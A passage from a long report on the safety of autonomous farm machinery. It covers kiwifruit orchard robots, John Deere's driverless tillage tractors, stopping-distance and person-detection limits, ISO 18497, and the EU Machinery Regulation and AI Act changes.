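A rubbish bin that was missing from the training images caused 94% of the false detections in the first row. Kiwifruit trunks caused most of the rest. The camera network missed about 6% of people, and the two lidar networks missed 11% and 17%, though these are error rates for single frames.

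An earlier camera network is a clearer example of a high test score that did not predict performance in an orchard. It classified each image as showing a person in the robot's way, a person elsewhere or nobody. It was correct on 99.4% of test images, but in an orchard it reported a person elsewhere in only two of 300 images. Bell recommended leaving the network out of the safety system.

### A fault-free robot can still miss someone

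A performance level limits how often faults disable a safety function, so it doesn't limit how often a working detector misses people. Suppose a robot meets one person an hour and its detector misses one person in 1,000. The robot would miss someone about once every 1,000 hours, even if its hardware never failed. That rate is 1,000 times the limit for level d and 10,000 times the limit for level e.

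Duplicating the computer wouldn't help, because two copies of the same network would miss the same picker. Different sensors and programs should help more, but a person behind tall weeds may be hidden from both the lidar and the cameras. Bell pointed out that another group had tested its lidar detector on upright people, so it was unclear whether the detector would notice someone who was tying a shoelace or had fallen. The vest detector has a similar weakness, because a crouching person's arms or the weeds may cover the strips. Bell reported the vest detector's results by distance, not by posture.

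ISO 13849-1 is still useful to a developer because it covers faults such as loose cables, failed sensors and jammed relays, which can injure people however good the detector is. But a safety case would need separate evidence that the detector recognises people in the postures and conditions of a working orchard.

### Driving, picking and pollinating

Driving was the AMMP's most successful task. The final version of the navigation software drove it for more than 10 kilometres in kiwifruit orchards without a detected error, whereas TerraSentia's best published average was 485 metres between interventions. But the AMMP had an easier route, with 1.4 metres of clearance on each side in a five-metre row. The turns were tighter, and in early tests the robot came within 20 centimetres of a post in 6 of 18 turns. Bell fixed this by making it turn more sharply when the lidar detected a post near its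 front corner. It then completed 36 turns in a row without coming that close. Someone still had to tune the route settings by hand for each orchard block.

The harvester was much further from commercial use. The target was for each arm to pick one fruit per second and for the machine to pick more than 80% of the crop. Williams, Ting and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements to and large‐scale evaluation of a robotic kiwifruit harvester*, report that an early version picked 51% of 1,456 fruit, averaging 5.5 seconds each. In 2018, its third season, the harvester picked 56%, dropped 9% and left 35% on the vines.

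Leaving fruit behind is less serious than dropping it, because people can pick the rest afterwards. Ting (2018), in *Comparison between Selective and Non-selective Kiwifruit Harvesters for Economic Viability*, calculated that a harvester breaks even only if it successfully picks at least 95% of the green fruit it detaches, or 97% of the gold. The 2018 figures give 56 / (56 + 9) = 86%. Ting attributes the high requirement to a "fruit value ratio" of 16 for green fruit and 30 for gold, apparently the value of a fruit divided by the cost of picking it. Even if the robot cost nothing, dropping one green fruit would cancel the savings from picking 16. Robotics Plus's chief technology officer told the NZ Herald that the robot handled fruit more gently and consistently than people did, but better handling can't make up for so many drops.

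The arms approached from below, where branches and wires blocked many of the fruit. In a check of 213 fruit, the original mechanism could reach 66%. A hooked mechanism that Bell designed could reach 81%, and a second harvester fitted with it picked 74% of the fruit it tried to pick. That figure isn't comparable with the original's 56%, which is a share of all the fruit in the test area.

*Robotic Pollination*, by Barnett, Seabright and colleagues, reports a November 2016 test of the pollination module. They calculated that the module had to hit 90% of flowers and use less than 800 grams of pollen per hectare to compete with existing methods. At 0.36 metres per second, it hit 81%. But it fired 1,045 shots to hit 594 flowers, and at that rate it would use about 4.2 kilograms of pollen per hectare, more than five times as much as a hand-operated sprayer. The extra pollen would cost US$8,660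 per hectare. Some of the hits were accidental, since the cameras and software detected only 74% of the flowers and stray shots reached others.

### Orchard robots since the trials

Robotics Plus moved on to smaller vehicles, which Bell had recommended as inherently safer. Future Farming's *New Zealand’s Robotics Plus beta tests Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2020) describes three that could each replace a heavy tractor and its driver, and RNZ's *Robotics Plus* (2022) reports on the company's orchard robot at an American farm-technology event. Autonomous Vehicle International describes sprayers for the company's vehicle that growers can adapt to different crops. A spraying machine doesn't have to handle fruit, which was the hardest part of the kiwifruit project.

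Picking has progressed more slowly. T&G Global's *World's first commercial robotic apple harvest* announced that the American company Abundant Robotics was picking apples in New Zealand orchards that the grower had replanted and pruned to suit the machine. Abundant closed in 2021. In Australia, Monash University's *Congratulations to the LMGA's robotic harvesting team* describes an apple-picking robot that was mounted on a commercial harvest platform and still had a year of field trials ahead.

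The growers' industry body, NZKGI, reports in *New Zealand kiwifruit harvest underway as first crop picked* that kiwifruit growers still need a large seasonal workforce from about March to June. For pollination, many growers use a simpler machine called the QuadDuster, which blows dry pollen into the canopy from a quad bike. A person drives the bike while a computer controls the flow of pollen. The NZ Herald reports that the QuadDuster covers about a quarter of the country's kiwifruit industry each year.

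## John Deere's driverless tractors in open fields

John Deere sells a kit that lets large tractors work with nobody in the cab. These tractors weigh about ten times as much as the kiwifruit robot and can work at nearly twice its top speed. They pull tillage tools, which loosen and level the soil before planting or after harvest. Tillage is a sensible job to automate first because, as Reid pointed out in *Your Farm and Autonomous Operations* (2025), nobody has to keep refilling the machine with seed or fertiliser. Reid, now at the University of Illinois, worked at Deere for 19 years.

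The kit fits several models built since 2020, according to *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades* (Miller, 2025). It has no lidar and uses sixteen cameras on the cab roof for a 360-degree view around the tractor and its tool. Willy Pell, who runs Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025* that a camera-only system is cheaper and easier to fit at the factory. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) lists field cultivators, high-speed disks, chisel ploughs and vertical tillage tools as compatible. AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* adds a deep ripper and field cultivators up to 69 feet (21 metres) wide for 2026.

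### How a job runs

Before the first job, the farmer maps the field by driving around its edge with a satellite receiver. Matt Krueger, who farms near East Grand Forks, Minnesota, tried a demonstration kit in 2025 and had to redraw maps that were already good. In Ag Geek Speak's *Using Autonomous Tractors on the Farm with Matt Krueger* (2025), he says the mapped boundary should stay about five feet from telephone poles and power boxes, because the machine may swing slightly outside it on a turn.

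Someone then drives the tractor to the field, sets the route and turns in the cab, and climbs out. In an interview for Kramer's *What We’ve Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (2026), Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at the Deere dealer RDO, says that once the farmer is about 150 feet (46 metres) away, they can start the job by swiping the screen in the phone app. The horn then sounds, the lights flash and the tractor sets off. Krueger puts the distance at about 1,000 feet, so either Deere has changed it or one of them is misremembering. John Deere advertises that the tractor also scans for obstacles and signals "all clear" before it moves.

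A neural network classifies every pixel of the camera images, and the software determines whether the ground is safe to drive over. Deere says this takes about 100 milliseconds. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) reports that the first version measured distance by comparing images from paired cameras and sorted pixels into five categories: drivable ground, sky, trees, large objects such as vehicles and animals, and the tractor's own tool.

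With categories like these, the network only has to avoid labelling a person as something the tractor can ignore; it doesn't have to identify them as a person. The worrying cases are someone in dusty clothes lying on bare soil, whom the network might label as ground, and someone standing right against the tool, whom it might label as part of the tool.

What happens after a stop depends on the cause. If dust blocks the cameras, the tractor waits and restarts by itself when the air clears. If an object is in the way, the tractor sends five pictures to Blue River, whose staff decide whether the tractor can drive around it. If the system detects a person or a vehicle, the farmer gets an alert and must return to the field to restart the tractor.

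Requiring someone to look before the tractor moves again is sensible, but the rule works only if the network classifies the person correctly. If it classifies a crouching person as an object, the decision to restart goes to the reviewers. In 2022, several reviewers had to agree that nothing was there before they restarted a tractor, and the process took about 23 seconds. Requiring agreement helps less than one might expect because the reviewers all look at the same pictures.

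### How many tractors work this way

Deere expected to ship a little over ten tractors in autumn 2022. In the first season of the current system, about 15 paying pilot customers ran 35 tractors, and the kits on these tractors had covered more than 50,000 acres (about 20,000 hectares) by the system's public launch in January 2025. That November, Deere's chief technology officer, Jahmy Hindman, said that the number of farms using the system "would round up to 100" (Reichenberger, 2025, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*). Hindman expected general availability to take a few more years. According to Zima, Deere had nevertheless just opened orders in every state except Alaska, Hawaii and California, which has a rule about operators.

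Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025) calls 2025 the first season in which many farmers saw the technology "working at scale". The article relies on Michael Porter, a Deere marketing manager. A hundred farms is also a small scale for American agriculture. Porter told AgWeb that some customers had run 5,000 to 7,000 acres in a year, at a cost of $40,000 to $50,000.

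The dealer's figures are more informative, although RDO also sells the system. RDO's customers covered 13,000 acres in 2025, with four tractors in spring and seven in autumn. Zima counted roughly 70 days of autumn work. On almost half of them, a tractor ran for at least five hours, not necessarily continuously, and a few days exceeded 12 hours. In 2024, the machines had stopped unnecessarily so often that Zima would not have predicted seven customers a year later.

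A 40-foot tool moving at 7 miles per hour covers about 34 acres an hour, so the 50,000 acres represent only roughly 1,500 hours of driving, or about 42 hours per tractor. Many more seasons at this rate would reveal the common faults but could not confirm compliance with performance level d's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

### Stopping 18 tonnes

Pell puts the machine's weight at 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes) in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025). The tractor's published top speed is 12 miles per hour (5.4 metres per second), at which it has about 260,000 joules of kinetic energy, 30 times as much as the kiwifruit robot at its fastest. A collision would be serious, so the system has to prevent it.

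The formula used earlier for the raspberry robot gives the stopping distance:

vt + v²/2a = 5.4t + 29.2/2a.

The calculation assumes a reaction time t of half a second, which allows for the image processing and for the brakes to take hold. Deere's advertising doesn't give the deceleration a, so the table uses three values. Loose soil reduces the tyres' grip, but a tool dragging through the ground helps slow the tractor.

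| Assumed deceleration (m/s²) | Time to stop | Range needed for a person standing still | Range needed for a person walking towards the tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 seconds | 17.3 metres | 26.1 metres |
| 2 | 3.2 seconds | 10.0 metres | 14.8 metres |
| 3 | 2.3 seconds | 7.6 metres | 11.0 metres |

Vision Systems Design gives the cameras' range as 24 metres, and Mobility Engineering Technology gives it as 25 metres "and beyond". Either range leaves a comfortable stopping margin with reasonable brakes, but at the lowest deceleration the tractor could not reliably stop for someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second.

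The usable range is also a little shorter than the stated figure. The cameras sit on the cab, so the range in front of the tractor excludes the length of the bonnet. With a 21-metre tool, a person in the path of the outer tip stands 10.5 metres to one side, so if they are 25 metres from the cab, they are only 22.7 metres ahead of it.

Deere increased the range by half over the first version, from 16 to 24 metres, and the speed by 40%. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra speed nearly doubled it and used up much of the extra range. At 4 miles per hour, the tractor would stop within 2.5 metres even at the lowest deceleration in the table.

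Porter told AgriNews that the tractor can stop "quicker than we would be able to react". This is plausible once the hazard is detected. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake travels 8.1 metres first, compared with 2.7 metres for the half-second assumed here for the tractor. But an attentive driver may notice somebody at the far end of the field and have half a minute to respond, while the cameras' range gives the tractor less than five seconds before it reaches a person who is standing still.

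### Finding a person in a field

A standing person comes into range at 25 metres, and at the lowest deceleration the system has to detect them before the tractor is within 17.3 metres. The tractor covers those 7.7 metres in about 1.4 seconds, enough time for 14 decisions at one every 100 milliseconds. The kiwifruit robot's camera network missed about 6% of people in single images. If Deere's network missed the same share and its misses were independent, it would practically never miss someone 14 times in a row.

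The misses won't be independent, though, because someone lying behind a ridge of stubble is about as hard to detect in the fourteenth image as in the first. The useful tests are therefore those with awkward postures, dust and darkness, and researchers have been collecting images for them for about a decade.

Most early work on detecting people focused on city streets. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) tested whether progress there carried over to farms, using a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. The team recorded video from two vehicles in two farm environments and labelled the people in it. Farm workers bend, reach and kneel more than pedestrians do, and plants hide them to varying degrees. The researchers believed theirs was the first public test set for detecting people anywhere off-road.

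*FieldSAFE* (2017) comes closer to the tractor's situation. It contains about two hours of recordings from mowing a 3.3-hectare Danish field set up with rocks, barrels and mannequins of adults and children. Four people also walked around at random, crossing the tractor's path several times and sometimes sitting or lying down. The recordings allow a fair comparison of detectors, but they cover only one field on one October day, and a detector that found all four people might still miss someone in different clothes.

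Dust has had less attention. *RB-Dust* (2023) reports no known public dataset showing people obscured by dust, and introduces one. A person stood 10, 20 or 30 metres from a camera while a tractor drove past and raised a cloud. These distances span the range in which Deere's system has to work, but the set has only 45 images, five for each combination of distance and dust level. A single extra miss therefore changes the measured miss rate for a combination by 20 percentage points.

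A newer approach learns what a clear field looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit, so developers don't have to define what a person looks like. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) describes an obstacle detector of this kind for a weeding rover in France, trained on 5,400 images of rapeseed without obstacles. In principle, it should flag a person lying down as readily as one standing up, but it should also flag a plastic bag. The test images, from rapeseed and maize, contained mostly tarpaulins, hoses, posts and debris, and only occasionally people. The rover also drives at no more than 1.2 metres per second, so it needs to detect obstacles only a metre or two ahead.

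Deere has far more data than any of these groups. By 2022 it had collected over 200 million image pairs in close to 20 states. Gaurav Bansal of Blue River told Vision Systems Design that year that the system performed better in the dark, because the tractor's own lamps give steadier light than the sun. That may be true of the average image, but it doesn't show how far away the network can detect a person in dark clothing. Deere advertises how fast the network makes a decision, but not how often it misses a person or stops when nothing is in the way. An outside laboratory could measure both by driving the tractor at full speed toward dummies, in dust and at night, including the child dummy that the French testers lay on the ground.

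### Dust, wind and a moth

Users talk much more about needless stops than about missed people. Pell recalls that when the tractor first ran at night with its lights on, a single moth could stop it because nobody had thought to train the network on insects. Retraining can fix such a problem once someone notices it.

Dust is a harder problem. Krueger compares the system to "a seven-year-old running a cultivator" and calls it extremely conservative about safety. The clay soil on that farm compacts easily, so it has to be dry before a heavy tractor goes on it, and dry soil makes dust. Deere's staff suggested slowing to about 4 miles per hour, but Krueger refused because the machine was only worth using if it worked as fast as one with a driver. Slowing down would have reduced both the dust and the stopping distance, so a farmer who refuses to slow down in order to maintain output also gives up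 some safety.

Hindman told Reichenberger that farmers now lay out their fields so that the tractor drives with or against the wind, because debris blowing across its path makes it stop. But Zima has found that when the wind is behind the tractor, its own dust can stay in front of the cameras, so it stops, restarts and stops again. On a dry, windy day, Zima advises changing direction or driving the tractor by hand. *The rise of the autonomous farm*, written by a Deere manager for TechRadar, also lists telling a blown object from an animal among the difficulties of farm work.

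A tractor that stops for dust has left its operating domain because it can't check the ground ahead, so the stop isn't false in quite the same sense as a stop for a moth. Restarting creates another hazard, because someone may have walked up to the stopped tractor to find out what was wrong. The cameras then have to detect a person close to the wheels or the tool. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes an earlier driverless tractor with blind spots below its front sensors and at its sides and rear. Deere says its own cameras have no blind spots, which would be easy for someone else to check.

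Krueger would like the tractor to keep going through dust in the middle of a field, where "it's probably fine", and understood that Deere was working on some kind of override. An example with invented numbers shows how much this might increase the danger. Suppose that a person is in the tractor's path once every 1,000 hours, that the detector misses 5% of people in clear air, and that a tenth of the working hours are dusty. In 100,000 hours, the tractor meets an average of 90 people in clear air and misses 4.5 of them. If it stops in dust, it misses no one else. If it drives on without being able to detect anyone, it also misses the ten people it meets in the dust, which more than triples the total.

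### How empty is the field?

Such an override would rely on nobody being there, as the present system already does to some extent. Deere chose large fields of maize and soybeans in the Midwest, where people on foot are rare. The farmer has to walk away before the tractor will start, and the tractor stays inside a mapped boundary. Hindman said the company's driverless lawnmower, still in development, would need to meet a higher safety standard than the earlier machines because it will encounter people more often.

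An injury from the tractor would be serious, and escape would be difficult. Someone in the middle of a 21-metre-wide tool's path would have to run 10.5 metres sideways. At 3 metres per second that takes 3.5 seconds, during which the tractor travels 19 metres. On the risk graph that the kiwifruit team used, the function that stops the tractor for people would therefore need level e if people were often in the field, but only level d if they rarely were.

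Designers can at least write the assumption down. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) gives a method for stating where and when a farm machine may work. In its example of a driverless combine harvester, people are allowed in the field only inside other machines, and the harvester works day and night except in heavy rain or dense fog. But a driver whose grain cart jams will climb down to look at it. The harvester is then outside its operating domain, and it can register this only by detecting the driver.

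The people most likely to walk into a field during tillage probably know the tractor is there, such as the farmer bringing fuel or an employee bringing a spare part. The app lets the farmer pause the machine or send it to a chosen place for refuelling, which is much safer than walking out in front of it. A child from the farmhouse would not have the app and so could not stop the tractor this way. Some earlier projects restricted access to the land while their driverless tractors were running, but few Midwestern farmers could fence several thousand acres.

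When the tractor works at night, fewer people are around, but nobody is supervising it. Porter describes a farmer who starts the tractor in spring, goes home and sleeps until morning. If the tractor stops for a person during the night, the alert goes to a sleeping farmer.

### One supervisor and several tractors

For a farmer who is awake, how much a stop matters depends on whether it requires a trip to the tractor. Zima's rule of thumb is that driverless tillage makes little sense if the farmer can't leave the machine for at least two hours. If three tractors each need a visit every two hours, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive there and back, the farmer makes 1.5 visits an hour and has no time for other work. To leave half the day free, the tractors would have to run for four hours between visits. Fewer than half of RDO's autumn days included at least five hours of running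 in total.

When the reviewers can clear a stop, the farmer doesn't have to make a trip, but the review still takes someone's time. If 100 tractors each stopped for an object every ten minutes, and three reviewers spent ten seconds on each case, the work would keep five people constantly busy. Hindman says that the system has no remote driver, and the reviewers don't steer, but some of the labour still moves from the cab to an office. Deere has an obvious reason to reduce that labour. The easiest way would be to make the network less sensitive, which would also make it miss more people.

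One person can supervise several machines when the land and the work are suitable. Reid describes a project in Florida citrus groves in which one "mission manager", in a truck or an office, replaced the drivers of three to five machines that sprayed and mowed. Over 18 months, the machines got 30% more done than they did with people driving, partly because better planning kept them from covering the same rows twice and partly because they drove faster between the trees than a nervous driver would. Reid worked on the project, so this assessment isn't independent.

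A sugar company in the same state is now trying something similar with large tractors. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that U.S. Sugar runs five Deere tractors around the clock. The tractors use a system from another company, Autonomous Solutions, and one operator oversees several of them from a command station. U.S. Sugar plans to extend the technology across its 255,000 acres over ten years. A company that controls so much land can keep staff near the machines and set rules about who enters the fields. A family farm with scattered fields has neither advantage, and a person still has to drive the tractor between fields.

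This supervision needs a data connection. Deere's tractors use either the mobile network or Starlink, a satellite internet service, depending on which signal is stronger. Some of Krueger's fields have poor reception, and the satellite link worked so well there that he bought another for a tractor with a driver, mainly to make phone calls.

The tractor's own computers process the camera images, so it can still stop for a person when it has no signal. But the supervisor may not receive the alert, and the reviewers can't clear an object without pictures of it. Deere also has to choose what the tractor does when the connection drops. Halting every time would add to the needless stops, while carrying on would leave nobody able to stop the tractor by phone.

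## The international farm-robot standard and the European machinery law

A manufacturer that wants to sell an autonomous farm machine in the European Union must decide, for example, what the machine does when its data connection drops, and record such decisions in a technical file. The law sets general safety duties, and ISO 18497, a voluntary international standard for automated farm machinery, gives more detail on how to meet them. If the manufacturer concludes that the machine complies, it signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the Union. Most machines don't need an outside check before this step.

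### From one document to four

ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition of its farm-robot standard in 2018 as a single document on the design of "highly automated" farm machines. In July 2024 it replaced that edition with a four-part one, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), to cover a wider range of machines and uses. The new edition does not apply to forestry, to work on public roads or to machines built before it came out.

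ISO 18497 gives general principles for all automated farm machinery. A more detailed standard for one type of machine, such as a weeding robot, would take precedence over it. ISO considers such standards necessary because farm machines vary too much for one set of rules. The draft of Part 4, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), stated in its scope that makers without a detailed standard would have to extend the principles through their own risk assessments. The published scope omits that sentence, but these makers are still in much the same position.

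Part 1 covers how the whole machine starts, what lights and sounds it gives, how it monitors itself and what it does after a fault. It also defines terms. ISO applies "autonomous" to combinations of functions rather than grades of machine, and rejected the six levels of automation used for cars. A cultivator that works a field alone but also does some jobs with a person at the controls is "semi-autonomous". John Deere's driverless tractors would fit that description. An "obstacle" is anything that can cause harm or suffer it, so the term covers rocks, people and bad ground.

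### Preventing missed people, without a number

Part 2 deals with obstacle protection. Makers must prevent the system from missing a person, detecting them late, misclassifying them or getting their position wrong. ISO lists 18 typical reasons for a missed or late detection. Some, such as crops, low sun and dust, appeared in the earlier cases. Less obvious reasons include that a thermal camera can't pick out someone at the same temperature as the surroundings, and that another program using the same processor may slow detection.

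The standard's list of misclassifications includes mistaking grass or crops that the machine could drive through for obstacles. The standard therefore covers needless stops, at least in principle.

Taken literally, the requirement is impossible to meet because no sensor works perfectly in all conditions, as ISO acknowledges. In practice, a maker has to reduce failures to an acceptable level, for which the standard sets no mandatory figure. Its material on detection performance is in an annex that ISO labels "informative", which means that makers don't have to follow it. The same is true of its recommendations on the size of the warning and hazard zones around the machine. A developer therefore has to use risk assessment to decide whether missing one person in 1,000 is good enough.

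The list is still useful because a team that works through all 18 reasons will probably find a few it had forgotten, and an outside reviewer can ask for evidence on each one.

### Staying inside the zone

A robot that detects people well can still hurt someone if it drives through a hedge onto a lane. Part 3 covers the systems that keep a machine inside its operating zone, whose boundary may be physical, such as a ditch, or virtual, such as a line on a satellite map. ISO excludes the zone itself from the scope. The maker has to show that the robot stays inside the boundary, while somebody else, usually the farmer, decides whether the boundary is in a sensible place. Krueger's five-foot margin around telephone poles is one such decision.

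National testers have devised specific tests for this part. Piovaccari and colleagues describe a French test in a whale-shaped field that has both sharp and wide corners and is scaled to the robot's size. The testers give the robot a route that crosses the edge and check whether it stays inside. For rice transplanters, Japanese testers simulate the ridges around a paddy and drive the machine at them forwards and backwards.

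### Checking the work

Part 4 sets out how makers check their work under the other three parts. It names five methods: inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis. A table gives the minimum for each requirement, and makers must use at least two of the five to check that the robot does not fail to detect people. The methods include many techniques that developers in earlier sections used, such as failure mode and effects analysis, fault injection and Markov models.

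In validation, the maker evaluates whether those methods suited the purpose, whether the risk has fallen as far as intended and whether the control system reaches its required performance level. ISO (2024) supplies test objects and example procedures, but again in informative annexes. The maker therefore has to judge for itself whether a test is adequate, such as one with five standing dummies at noon, and may later have to defend that choice in court.

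For the performance level, Part 4 lets makers use either ISO 13849-1, the general standard that the kiwifruit team chose, or ISO 25119, the standard for control systems on tractors and farm machinery. ISO 25119 covers a control system's initial concept, hardware and software development, production and later modifications. Engineers using it grade safety functions from a to e according to the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and its "controllability", meaning how easily someone could still prevent it after a failure.

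Controllability is the difficult factor for a machine without a driver. If the automatic steering fails on an ordinary tractor, the driver can brake, but with a driverless tractor the only person able to react may be the one standing in front of it, so the same fault can require a higher grade. Like ISO 13849-1, ISO 25119 mainly addresses faults, not cases where a working detector fails to recognise people.

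### The law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 that did not mention autonomous vehicles. It was due to apply from 14 January 2027, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists a correction that moved the date to 20 January.

A separate 2013 regulation covers tractors, and Piovaccari and colleagues point out that it doesn't address autonomy either. The new rules therefore apply more clearly to a purpose-built weeding robot than to a conventional tractor with a driverless kit.

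The Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions, within its travel and working area, without permanent interaction from an operator. Such a machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. Few farmers can enclose a field, so most makers will have to rely on detection. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation, but the maker chooses whether the machine stops or continues.

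The regulation also introduces a supervisory function, which lets a person monitor the machine remotely without watching it all the time. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations. It must not be able to run when the supervisory function is inactive.

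These rules would affect some of the practices described earlier. A remote worker who restarts a machine after looking at a few still pictures may not have the complete and accurate view that the regulation requires. It is less clear whether a farmer asleep beside a phone counts as supervising. The supervisory function is active, since the phone will ring, but the farmer can't respond to the alert until they wake up.

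### When an outsider has to check

Makers of most machinery may assess its conformity themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists exceptions, including six categories in Part A for which the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body examines only those systems, not other parts such as the brakes.

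The main uncertainty is what "self-evolving" means. Nearly all the person detectors in earlier sections are networks that developers trained and then fixed before use. On one reading, such a network counts as self-evolving because its behaviour evolved from data instead of being programmed, so a notified body has to examine it. Piovaccari and colleagues seem to take this view, because they describe autonomous machines with machine-learning capabilities and AI-based safety systems as high-risk. On the other reading, a fixed network no longer evolves, so the maker may assess it without a notified body, like any other software.

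The wording seems to favour the second reading slightly, but the reasons for wanting an outside check favour the first, because a fixed network can fail in ways its developers didn't foresee, as one did in the kiwifruit project. A network retrained on the farm, as in the AdaCropFollow experiments, would be self-evolving on either reading. But that network steers the robot and doesn't detect people, so it might not count as ensuring a safety function.

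For self-evolving systems that ensure safety, the regulation also requires the machine to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.

### The AI Act and the change of 2026

A person detector based on machine learning could also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The maker might then have had to comply with both laws for the same detector.

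The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It took effect on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now go into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add them by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a type of law it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states. An earlier amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024), concerned emergency procedures and matters little for farm robots.

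Industry had pressed for the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. That is an upper limit from an interested party, but even a fraction of it would be a large sum for a company that has sold 30 robots.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* makes the opposing case that machinery makers now face no equivalent AI-specific obligations until the delegated act arrives, and that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show why.

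The gap is smaller than the article suggests. The AI Act's requirements for AI built into products were due to apply in August 2027, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. That is also the European Commission's deadline for the delegated act. So even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, its makers would have had no such duties before then. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027, including the one-year record of decisions for self-evolving systems. But the records are for proving conformity to the authorities on request, so the forklift driver in the example might never see them.

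The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament's summary, the definition now covers only AI systems likely to harm people's health and safety or property. A detector that stops a robot when it senses a person would presumably still qualify. Social Europe is more concerned about further narrowing, which might exclude AI-supported braking.

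### Standards that have yet to catch up

If a machine follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European edition of ISO 18497 has an annex that relates the standard to the requirements of the 2006 directive, not to those of the regulation that replaces it.

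The annex to Part 1 links the standard to only 15 of the directive's requirements, including those on reliable controls, safe starting and warnings, and marks about 75 as not covered. Many of those 75 either don't apply to a driverless machine, such as the ones on seating, or belong in other standards. But the uncovered requirements also include those on stopping, rolling over and uncontrolled movements, so compliance with ISO 18497-1 means much less than a buyer might assume.

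EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI were available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they are, makers may use standards adopted under the AI Act to support a presumption of conformity. Makers can also comply without any harmonised standard, but they must then argue each point from the text of the law.

### One weeding robot and its CE mark

A hypothetical small company plans to start selling a 500-kilogram robot in spring 2027. The robot hoes sugar beet at one metre per second.

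| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the robot, its intended use and foreseeable misuse | Maker | Description and stated limits |
| Identify hazards and reduce the risks | Maker | Risk assessment |
| Set a performance level for each safety function | Maker | Safety requirements |
| Test detection, stopping, boundaries and faults | Maker or a hired laboratory | Test reports |
| Examine the detector, if it is self-evolving | Notified body | Type-examination certificate |
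| Explain safe use and the remaining risks | Maker | Instructions |
| Take responsibility for compliance | Maker | EU declaration of conformity and CE mark |

The company considers two detectors. One is a lidar program that, like one on the kiwifruit robot, stops the robot when any object comes too close. The company can assess this detector itself. It runs the tests, completes the technical file, signs the declaration and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks to see it.

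The other detector is a camera network that distinguishes people from tall weeds, so the robot makes fewer unnecessary stops. If the network counts as self-evolving, the usual route is type examination. The notified body examines the design and a sample of the detector, and the company must then ensure that every unit matches the approved type. This takes time and money, and a later change to the network may require another review. Because of the law, a small maker could therefore favor the lidar program, which is easier to check but may stop for every tall weed. A company could also freeze the network before sale and argue that no outside examination is necessary.

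Neither route requires the company to meet a stated detection rate. If a robot encounters 20 people a day over a 100-day season, it would miss 20 of them with a target of 99% and two with a target of 99.9%. A company could judge either target acceptable in the risk assessment in its technical file, and a farmer comparing the two robots would see the same CE mark on both.

The instructions then pass some of the remaining risk to the farmer. They might require daylight, trained workers and no children in the field. These limits are reasonable, but the company can't enforce them.

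### Voluntary codes in Australia, Britain and Japan

Codes of practice deal more directly with what happens on the farm. The Australian code followed the review that three crop research bodies funded in 2020. Grain Producers Australia and groups representing machinery companies and precision agriculture published it in 2021 for field machinery with autonomous functions. It advises farmers, suppliers and workers on assessing risks, preparing a site and responding to emergencies. The code is voluntary, but Australian work safety law still requires a farm business to do what is reasonably practicable to protect people. This approach suits large grain farms, where one business controls the land and few strangers walk across it.

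Britain's BS 8646, which the national standards body BSI published in 2023, is a code of practice for using autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. It contains recommendations, not requirements, so a farm can't fail it. It is most useful for questions that a manufacturer can't settle in the factory, such as who may enter a field with a public footpath. Within the United Kingdom, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms, but not in Great Britain.

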